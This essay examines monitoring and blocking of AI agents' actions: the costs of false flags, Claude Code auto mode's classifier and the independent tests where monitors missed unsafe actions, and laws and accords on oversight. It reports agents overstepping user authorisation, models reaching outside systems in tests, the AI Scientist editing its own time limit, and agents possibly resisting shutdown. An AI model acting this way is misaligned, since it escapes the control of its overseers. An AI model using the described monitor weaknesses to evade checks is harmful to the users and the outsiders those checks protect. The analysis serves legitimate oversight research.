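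The models' decisions under the high-cost prompt were worse than rejecting every change. Kudum and colleagues got better results when they took the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt and used ordinary software to apply the high-cost threshold, though the software then rejected nearly every change. An operator that wants a usable p should probably ask the model only about the action, without mentioning costs.

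### Blocking an action or suspending an operator

C is the cost of a particular response, so a harsher response needs stronger evidence. Holding back one email costs the shop little, while suspending all of its agents might cost $50,000. If the suspension would prevent $10,000 of harm, it is justified only when the probability of wrongdoing is above 83%. A flag that is right 1.8% of the time can justify holding an email or reading a trace, but is far too weak for an automatic fine or suspension.

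Several flags over time can be better evidence than one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers the same difficulty with computer users. So few of them are hackers that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the system useless. The paper instead proposes waiting-time policies, which set how long to wait before acting on an alarm.

For AI agents, waiting might help because it makes differences between operators easier to detect. Suppose two operators each run agents that take 10,000 actions a day. The first operator's agents take one harmful action a day, and the second's take ten. The monitor described above would flag the first operator about 51 times a day and the second about 59 times. Daily counts of that size vary by about 7 by chance, so one day's counts are weak evidence of a difference. Over 30 days the totals would be about 1,527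 and 1,769, a gap roughly six times as large as the chance variation.

False flags probably don't fall evenly on all operators, though this comparison assumes they do. *StepGuard* (2026) examined 307 false positives from a monitor that checks agents' tool calls and found that 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. Abbasi and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions designed to be hard to classify. An operator whose agents make payments all day could therefore receive more flags than a careless operator whose agents only edit text. A person should check a sample of the flags before anyone imposes a penalty, and successful appeals can help show how many were wrong.

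### Auto mode in Claude Code

The best-documented example of automatic blocking is auto mode in Claude Code, which replaces many of the agent's approval prompts with a classifier. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a classifier decides which of an agent's actions to block. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project pass without a check. Most other actions, including commands that run programs, go to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the case before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, because these might lead it to approve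 an action it should block.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| | False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Misses, 52 real "overeager" actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The classifier missed nine of 52 such actions, or 17%, and sampling error alone leaves a plausible range of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

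Anthropic doesn't report how often agents' actions are harmful, so the share of blocks that are correct is unknown. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, about 2% of blocks would be correct, compared with 0.1% for the first stage alone. Auto mode can work with so many wrong blocks because each one causes little disruption. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system prompts a human.

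Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false blocks alone could produce that figure. At a rate of 0.4% per tool call, they would appear in about 10% of sessions with 26 tool calls.

The realistic alternative to auto mode is a user clicking through prompts. Users accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's earlier account, and 97% according to its later one. Most of those actions were presumably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts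 stopped only about 5%. The gap between testers and auto mode is very large, though the testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the result.

Anthropic also used a model to grade harm from 0 to 10 in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A fully reversible change to a local file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The scores allow a comparison of the two modes, but they don't give the harm a monetary value, so they can't be used to estimate H.

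### Results from other tests

OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted environment and needed no review. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. In tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The 99.1% figure measures accuracy only if the users' approvals were correct, which is doubtful given how Anthropic's testers performed.

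Independent tests have produced much worse figures for auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling a user's old computing job when other people had jobs with similar names. Of the 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe ones and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. It missed so many partly because 93 of the actions were file edits, which the classifier never examines. Among the 160 actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

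Ji and colleagues stress that their test does not contradict Anthropic's figures, because it uses much harder cases than everyday work. The test does show that an operator can't assume a published error rate will hold for its own tasks. Even with these poor results, 27 of the 49 blocks were correct (55% precision), because more than half of the actions in the test were unsafe.

Some errors come from what the monitor can see. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid harmful behaviour inside programs that a user had asked the agent to run. For each of the 102 dangerous tasks, they made a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless program. They ran auto mode with an agent and a classifier model that were both different from Anthropic's. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval system.

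Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace, shows a language model what changed, and undoes everything if the model rejects the changes. Caper reduced harm to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. Without the report of what changed, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins. The method suits commands whose effects stay on one computer, so the shop could not use it for emails.

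A monitor may have a low false-block rate only because it rarely intervenes. The guardrail in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) had a false-positive rate of 0.5% but recovered only 19.9% of the agents' failures. In *OSGuard* (2026), a test of monitors for computer-use agents, the monitor DeAction was right in 82% of the cases it labelled unsafe but missed 79% of the unsafe actions.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

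One might expect these difficulties to disappear as models improve. Better agents should take fewer harmful actions, but that lowers the precision of any monitor whose error rates stay the same:

| Harmful actions per million | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.18% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 5,000 | 0.02% |

With H at $10,000, a fall from 100 to 10 harmful actions a day cuts the harm that unmonitored agents would do from $1,000,000 to $100,000 a day. But false blocks still cost $250,000 a day, and precision is 0.18%, below the 0.5% threshold, so blocking now costs more than it saves. To keep precision at 1.8%, the monitor's false-block rate would also have to fall tenfold, from 0.5% to 0.05%.

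Monitors may improve that much, since they run on the same kinds of models. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted. Abbasi and colleagues got mixed results when they ran AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released, with two models. On one benchmark, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 17.3% with the older Llama 3.3. On a second benchmark, it wrongly flagged 31.3% with Claude and 22.1% with Llama.

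In tests by Wu and colleagues where approvers could not see a command's effects, replacing a weaker approver with a stronger one reduced harm from 25.5% to 17.6% of dangerous tasks but raised false blocks from 53.9% to 61.8% of the matching safe tasks. Better information about the effects reduced false blocks far more than a better model did.

More capable agents may also receive wider permissions, making the remaining harmful actions more serious. If one such action cost $1,000,000, the threshold would be only 0.005%, and blocking would be worthwhile even at a precision of 0.18%. As harmful actions become rarer, the case for blocking depends more on H, which is also harder to estimate from few past cases.

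## What makes monitoring rules binding, and whether they should be

An operator can use the cost calculation to tell when blocking is worthwhile, but the calculation doesn't oblige the shop to run a gate or to include harm to its customers when it estimates H. Software design, a contract, a law or a public promise could each hold the shop to its refund rule. They differ in who can lift the rule and what happens when someone breaks it.

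### Four ways a rule can bind

| What binds the shop | Example | Who can lift it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical design | A gate holds back emails that promise unapproved refunds | Whoever controls the gate's settings | The email does not go out, unless the agent gets around the gate |
| Contract | The mail service's terms require a gate for agents' emails | The shop and the mail service, by agreement | The shop loses its account or owes damages |
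| Law | A statute requires shops to check agents' emails | The legislature, or a court that strikes the statute down | A fine, an official order or a lawsuit |
| Public promise | The shop's website states that a person approves every refund | The shop | Bad publicity and perhaps lost customers |

Only technical design acts before the harm occurs. But it binds the agent much more tightly than the shop, because whoever controls the constraints can remove them. An explanatory recital to the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself", which leaves the operator free to override them. Design binds an operator only when someone else controls the settings. For example, Anthropic runs its own classifiers for prohibited cyber activity on its released models, and a shop that uses Claude can't simply switch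 them off.

A contract can put another company in that position. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, recommends that organisations using agents require access to incident records and independent review. A large bank might negotiate such terms with a developer, but a small shop will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms. The shop's customers are not party to its contract with the developer, so the two companies can drop a term that protects customers without asking them.

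How hard a law is to undo depends on who made it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied mainly to federal agencies, and President Trump revoked it with a signature in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. By contrast, the EU's Parliament and Council had to pass a new regulation just to postpone parts of the AI Act.

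Whoever makes a public promise can withdraw it or quietly let it lapse. Fifteen AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". They included testing by outside experts but set no penalty for a company that skipped it.

### The White House accord

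The most prominent recent promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

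1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
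4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from these teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", but it had no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump argued that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, and said that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and so might treat some broken promises as offences. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

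The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and announce a plan with dates for technical safety controls |
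| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance |

The dates make some failures easier to see. In January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be embarrassing. But a company could meet every deadline without an auditor examining any agents, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also set their own minimum standards. The commitment to hold a board meeting is even weaker. In the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by that date.

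A company that breaches the accord therefore risks only embarrassment and the president's displeasure. Both can matter to a company that wants government contracts or is about to sell shares, but they are unpredictable, and the president may lose interest or have reasons to overlook a breach.

The accord's main advantage is that it came quickly. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models reached outside systems during tests, and the first commitment addresses that problem. The text also leaves room for later laws, and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. But the accord leaves out nearly everyone who runs agents. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell gates or guardrails for agents, have not signed it, and businesses that only use agents, like the shop, have made no commitments.

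### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act contains legal duties to log, oversee and suspend AI systems, but they do not apply yet and will cover only "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products the EU already regulates. Others are stand-alone systems in listed fields, which include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

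The shop's customer service agent is in none of these fields. If the shop used another agent to rank applicants for a warehouse job, that one would probably count as high-risk and these duties would follow:

- **Logging (Article 12).** The system must be able to record events automatically while it runs.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* sets out. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it with what the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya calls a "stop" button or a similar procedure.
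- **Duties of the operator (Article 26).** The shop, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell both its workers and the applicants that it uses the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk in the Act's sense, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives these duties in full.

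A breach of Article 26 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the compliance site Standard Intelligence. For a small business, the Act sets the limit at the lower of the two.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines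 in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of these standards had appeared, on quality management.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has gained time without fixing this.

Articles 14 and 26 cover what a system does as well as what a company writes about it, but they don't generally require a gate. Article 26 requires the shop to suspend a system that presents a risk, but not to check each action beforehand. Stopping the system can't recall a rejection letter that has already gone out. The Act comes closest to requiring a gate for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

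Some people think the Act already implies more. *Article 14 at runtime* (Sirkkavaara, 2026), a post on a European Commission forum, argues that the oversight duty has force for agents only if it applies to each individual action. An agent that may read, export and delete data can do serious damage through a series of calls that each look harmless. The system should therefore permit, deny or escalate every consequential action and record the reason. Sirkkavaara develops a tool for this kind of oversight, so he has an interest in the stricter reading.

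Another forum member, Remy Wehrung, replied that checking everything would amount to permanent suspicion, and that banks do not review every keystroke of every employee. The first question, Wehrung said, is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction and send a small fraction to a person. He added that nobody can check the reasons for a permission without evidence of what the agent did with it. The Act does not prescribe a technical method, so both readings remain possible until standards or courts settle the matter.

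Organisations can treat even a duty to act as paperwork. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes teams that offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

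### State laws and laws that are not about AI

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

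Most of this concerns documents, but a large developer also violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own published framework, so the law gives a public promise legal force. If a company wrote the accord's controls into its framework and then ignored them, California could seek a penalty, although the accord itself provides for none. The company could rewrite the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

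New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It places similar duties on large developers, requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law requires a developer to block any particular action, and neither applies to the shop.

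Older laws can apply more directly to an agent's actions. OpenAI faces a class action in California over a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball reports that the plaintiffs rely on the state's law against unauthorised computer access, and cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't use the system's autonomy as a defence. If the court agrees, a developer could be liable for what its agent did even if its safety documents were in order.

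Data protection law similarly applies whether a clerk or an agent handles personal data. In the UK, the Information Commission enforces this law and can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches. It made enquiries about the testing of AI agents in October 2026, but an enquiry is only a request for information and may end without any finding.

Of these laws, the statutes written for advanced AI mostly regulate what developers publish and report, while the laws that punish an agent's actions apply after the harm and don't require anyone to have monitored the agent.

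### The argument for a duty to monitor

Should the law go further and require operators to monitor agents and block certain actions? The argument for such a duty has four premises:

1. AI agents harm people who did not choose to use them.
2. Voluntary monitoring leaves gaps.
3. Monitoring can identify violations.
4. A duty to monitor does less harm than it prevents.

Rejecting any one of them is enough to resist the conclusion, though a narrower duty might survive.

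### Harm to people who did not choose the agent

The shop has some reason to prevent its agent from sending a customer a bad email, because it may lose her business. It has much less reason to protect a stranger. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no dealings with the agent that sent them a false tip, so they could not have asked for better monitoring in advance.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article, compares AI agents with human agents such as employees and trustees. Agency law has long recognised that a business acting through agents can do more than its owner could alone, which exposes the public to more risk. Kolt also argues that developers should not build agents with "single-minded loyalty" to their users, since an agent that serves its user perfectly may harm other people in doing so.

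AI agents do seem to harm outsiders, but the size of the harm is unknown. The documented harm appears small and comes from a few sources. Anthropic judged the impact of its agents' unintended actions on real websites to be minimal, and classified under 1% of its customers' tool calls as irreversible. Several of the worst incidents happened during developers' own tests, which supports strict rules for those tests more clearly than it supports a duty on every company. But the Philadelphia police learned about the tip only because Anthropic told them, and victims who never find out aren't counted.

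### Gaps in voluntary monitoring

The evidence for gaps is stronger. Staufer and colleagues found little or no documented usage monitoring for 12 of the 30 agents in their index. In email security, many domain owners who adopt DMARC still ask for no action against forged messages, while US federal agencies moved quickly once a directive set a deadline.

The best objection is that law leaves gaps too, and may be slower to close them. Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks actions before they run, had become the default by November 2026, more than a year before the AI Act's duties for the listed high-risk fields start. A legal duty can also lock in a poor method. If the EU had specified in 2024 how to monitor an agent, it would have done so before most of the tests described above existed.

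Still, companies have a particular reason to offer something like auto mode, because it spares paying users many interruptions and makes them safer. Operators will probably monitor voluntarily when they or their customers benefit. They are less likely to pay for a monitor that mainly benefits strangers, and the case for a duty to monitor is strongest there. A badly enforced duty might change little, so the likelihood of a penalty also matters.

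### Whether monitoring can identify violations

Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring will work well for AI agents. Complete monitoring is rarely possible even with human agents, because it costs too much and because people often hire an agent when they lack the skill to do the work or judge it. Some decisions also can't be judged when they are made. A client may be unable to tell whether an investment adviser's choice was sound until years later, if ever.

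AI agents add to these difficulties because they work at a speed and scale that people can't follow, and may take unexpected actions. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price on the "basic tautological challenge" of using humans to monitor systems designed to outperform humans. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. If people trusted agents more because a monitor was present, the monitor's failure could do wider damage.

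Kolt also describes ways AI agents are easier to observe than people. They can produce detailed records automatically, developers can read their intermediate reasoning (though it may not reflect how the agent reached a decision), and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with employees.

A workable monitoring duty would name specific actions, such as payments above a set amount or the permanent deletion of someone else's data. A general duty to prevent "harmful behavior" would leave operators unsure what it required and overseers with little to measure them against. A monitor can check whether an email promises a refund and whether an employee approved it, but it can't reliably check whether an agent gave good business advice. Error rates also matter, since even an accurate monitor produces mostly false flags when violations are rare.

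Even an accurate monitor is not enough for Kolt, who writes that monitoring identifies problems but does not "penalize or prevent them". That is true of a log, but a gate does prevent the actions it catches. The difficulty lies with penalties. Kolt lists three ways of holding a human agent to account and finds that none transfers easily:

- The principal can end the relationship. Shutting down an AI agent may be costly if important work depends on it, and some agents might resist.
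- The law can impose fines or prison. An AI agent does not by default value money or freedom. Developers could try to make it value them, but an agent with its own money would have interests that conflict with its user's, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to avoid shutdown.
- Others can withhold their trust or approval. An AI agent may be indifferent to its reputation, although its developer is not.

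Kolt adds that many failures of AI agents come from a lack of competence, which threatening them with penalties can't fix. Any penalty therefore has to fall on a company or a person, and the law must specify which.

### Blame without power

Passi and Singh think the wrong people often end up responsible. They studied a computational biology laboratory where researchers test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks, and from this they derived four conditions for effective oversight. The person in charge needs to know enough about what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over it, and be able to intervene in time.

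Imagine that a new law requires human oversight of customer service agents, and a shop names its clerk as the overseer. Forty times an hour, she has to approve or reject a draft email. She can't see which records the agent read, and her manager expects her to work quickly. When an email leaks another customer's address, the trace shows that she approved it. Passi and Singh describe people in this position as "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for failures that others shaped, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

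More reliable agents can make this worse, because people become complacent when failures are rare. An output can also look fine even when there were problems in the steps that produced it. Passi and Singh describe The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that automates research. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A person who saw only the final result might not have known about the attempt.

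They would divide responsibility between developers and operators. Developers should make an agent's work easy to inspect and give users practical controls before it starts. Operators should assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Article 26 already sets most of these requirements for operators, although it mentions "necessary support" rather than time.

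This objection is serious against a duty that a company can satisfy by naming a person. It is weaker against a duty to run a gate, because a gate can hold back the email whether or not the clerk is paying attention. The evidence is also limited, since scientists care unusually much about how someone reached a result, and this kind of fieldwork can show why oversight is difficult but not how often employers punish the overseer. Legislators should place the duty on the operator and developer, and protect employees who had no real power to prevent the failure.

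### Privacy, power and cost

A duty to keep records threatens privacy more than a duty to block actions does. Six months of the shop's traces would be useful to a thief or a suspicious employer. But a gate that stores nothing leaves no evidence for an appeal or an inspection. A law could require full records only for blocked or irreversible actions and a short retention period for everything else, but inspectors would then miss some harms that build up slowly across hundreds of ordinary decisions.

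Compulsory monitoring also gives someone power over what agents may do. If the law accepted only a few approved monitors, their makers, most likely the companies that already develop the models, would hold this power over a large part of the economy. A government could also misuse monitoring, for instance by requiring a gate that blocks fraudulent payments to block donations to a banned charity or messages to journalists as well. Wehrung worried in the forum debate that if nobody can inspect the monitoring software, the law has only moved the opacity from the agent to its supervisor. He would prefer open-source tools. Published rules and a choice of monitors would reduce the danger, but no design removes it, because a system that can stop harmful actions can also be used to stop legitimate ones.

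Wrong blocks are another reason not to impose a general duty to block. The monitor in the earlier example was worth running when each harmful action cost $10,000 but not when each cost $1,000, so a general duty would do damage in the second case. This again favours a duty limited to actions that are irreversible or very harmful, especially to outsiders. A complicated duty would also be harder for small businesses to meet than for large ones, which is a reason to let small businesses comply by using the default settings of a product they already have.

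### Liability after harm

The main alternative to binding monitoring rules is to let operators monitor as they like and make them pay for the harm their agents cause. An operator that expects to pay will buy a monitor when it is worth the price, so no official has to decide which actions to check. Courts could assess harm that has already happened instead of guessing at it in advance, as a regulator must.

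Someone still has to decide who pays when an agent causes harm. Several companies may have contributed to the same harmful action, and each can blame the others or the agent's autonomy. Kolt warns against reducing liability as an agent's independence grows, because operators could then escape liability by controlling their agents less. He suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

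Agency law also makes a principal liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. If a court applied a comparable rule to AI, it might treat the lack of a monitor as negligence, which would create something close to a duty to monitor without a new statute. But negligence usually requires foreseeable harm, and AI agents often behave in ways that nobody foresaw. Kolt fears that if the law held specialised AI agents to a higher standard, as it does human specialists, the richest developers might avoid building them and leave the field to companies that produce less safe agents.

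Liability gives an operator too little reason to be careful when it can't pay for the harm or when victims can't trace it. Suppose a monitor lowers the yearly chance of an accident by Δp. Let H be the harm, W the most the operator could pay, and d the chance that the victims identify the operator and prove their case. The operator's expected saving from the monitor is:

saving = Δp × d × (the smaller of H and W)

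Say the shop's agent has a 1% chance each year of leaking data in a way that costs customers $5 million. A $5,000-a-year monitor would halve that chance, preventing $25,000 of expected harm a year. But the shop's total assets are $200,000, so even if customers always traced the leak, the monitor would save the shop only 0.5% of $200,000, or $1,000 a year, and the shop wouldn't buy it. If customers traced half of all leaks, the shop would save $500 a year, while a company that could pay the full $5 million would save $12,500 and would buy the monitor.

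By this reasoning, the case for a duty is strongest for small operators whose agents can do large or untraceable damage. Existing laws mostly take the opposite approach. SB 53 and the RAISE Act target the richest developers, also with good reason, because the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what even those companies can pay. Compulsory insurance could fill part of the gap for small operators. An insurer that had to cover the $5 million would probably insist on the monitor, so the shop would have a contractual duty to use it.

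A duty can also be combined with liability. A reasonable combination would require gates for a short list of irreversible actions that affect outsiders and leave the rest to liability. Liability would still depend on some compulsory record-keeping, because a customer whose data leaked has to prove which company's agent leaked it, and the best evidence is usually a trace that belongs to the company she is suing.

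## How people, firms and AI agents respond to monitoring that seems unfair

A law or an insurer can make the shop run a gate, but can't make its clerk cooperate. If she thinks the gate is unfair, she may send emails from her own account or tell the agent that every refund has been approved. A false block then does harm beyond the delay it causes, and the trace becomes less reliable as evidence.

A little evasion can cancel the net benefit of a monitor. Each day, the monitor in the earlier example caught 90 harmful actions and wrongly blocked harmless ones at a cost of $250,000. If each harmful action costs $3,000, the monitor prevents $270,000 of harm, which is $20,000 more than the wrong blocks cost. But if staff route 8% of those 90 actions around the monitor and still send the harmless ones through it, it prevents only about $248,000 of harm while the wrong blocks still cost $250,000,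 so it is no longer worth running.

Procedural fairness is fairness in how someone reaches a decision, whether or not the result is favourable. If the gate holds back an email, tells the clerk why, and lets her manager check it within minutes, the clerk may accept the process as fair even if the email stays blocked. If a software fault lets through an email that breaks the refund rule, the clerk gets the result she wanted but is unlikely to call the process fair.

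### Six criteria for a fair process

In 1976 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria that people use to judge procedures for handing out rewards, punishments or resources. These criteria can also apply when an AI agent's action is blocked. Suppose the shop's manager approves a refund by phone, and the clerk asks the agent to email the customer a confirmation. The gate blocks the email because no approval appears in the agent's path.

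| Criterion | What it requires | The blocked email |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same treatment for different people and at different times | The gate would block this email for any clerk on any day, though a language model acting as the judge might not |
| Lack of bias | No self-interest or prejudice in the decision | The gate's maker should not earn more when it blocks more, and clumsy English should not raise the chance of a block |
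| Accuracy | Good information and sound reasoning | The gate fails, because it has no record of the phone call |
| Correctability | A way to reverse bad decisions | The manager can release the email before the customer gives up |
| Representation | Attention to the concerns of those affected | Clerks helped to write the refund rule, and this clerk can report the phone call |
| Ethicality | Respect for basic moral standards, for example no deception or spying | The shop has told its clerks what the gate reads, and it does not read their private messages |

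The criteria can conflict. The gate could have avoided this mistake if the shop had recorded and transcribed its staff's phone calls, but that would have made the monitoring less ethical even as it improved accuracy.

In *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), the psychologist Tom Tyler tested the criteria on 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. He found that seven things independently affected whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly, including honesty, ethical conduct, a chance to state one's case, the quality of the decision, and a chance to correct errors. Consistency is what fixed rules do best, but it was not one of the seven, so it may do little to make automated gates seem fair.

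People can also misjudge whether a process is fair. The clerk sees only which of her emails the gate has blocked, not its false-block rate. Even a very accurate gate may look arbitrary if it blocks emails without explanation. Tyler and others have found that a chance to speak is sometimes enough to make a process seem fair, even when it has no influence on the decision. An operator could exploit this by adding a comment box that nobody reads. Staff surveys therefore can't replace checking how many blocks were wrong.

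### Evidence from policing

The best-known evidence that fairness affects compliance comes from studies of the police and the courts. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler's team interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later. The interviewers asked residents how often they broke six everyday laws, including those against illegal parking, littering, drunk driving and shoplifting.

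People who saw the authorities as legitimate, meaning roughly that they were entitled to be obeyed, reported breaking these laws less often. This held after Tyler accounted for how likely people thought they were to be caught. Personal morality was more strongly linked to compliance than legitimacy was. Among residents who had dealt with the police or courts, fair treatment explained views of legitimacy better than a favourable result did.

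Tyler interviewed people twice, which let him account for their earlier attitudes, but he could not show that fair treatment caused their compliance. Nagin and Telep (2017), in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*, accept that perceived fairness, legitimacy and compliance are correlated, but argue that research has not established a causal link. Someone who already respects the police may see the same traffic stop as fairer and also drive more carefully. Upbringing or neighbourhood could affect both perceived fairness and compliance. A study of perceptions also doesn't show how compliance would change if an authority changed its behaviour, which is what the shop or a regulator needs to know.

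A randomised trial by Weisburd and colleagues (2022), *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, comes closer to answering that. It randomly assigned 120 small, high-crime areas in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, either to officers who had received about a week of intensive training in procedural fairness or to officers who had not. Both groups gave their areas extra patrols, so the comparison separates the effect of the training from that of the extra police presence.

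Observers who accompanied the officers found that the trained ones listened more and were more neutral and respectful. The trained officers also made far fewer arrests, and recorded crime in their areas fell by 14% relative to the other areas. Residents of their areas were less likely to think the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. But residents' ratings of procedural fairness and police legitimacy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

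These last two results concern the middle steps of Tyler's explanation, in which fair treatment makes an authority seem legitimate and legitimacy leads to compliance. Crime fell without a detectable change in either. Many residents may never have met the trained officers, so the survey could have missed a change among those who did. Or the training may have reduced crime in some other way. The trial is good evidence that an authority can behave more fairly without losing control, but it is weaker evidence about why people comply.

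### Employees who know they are being watched

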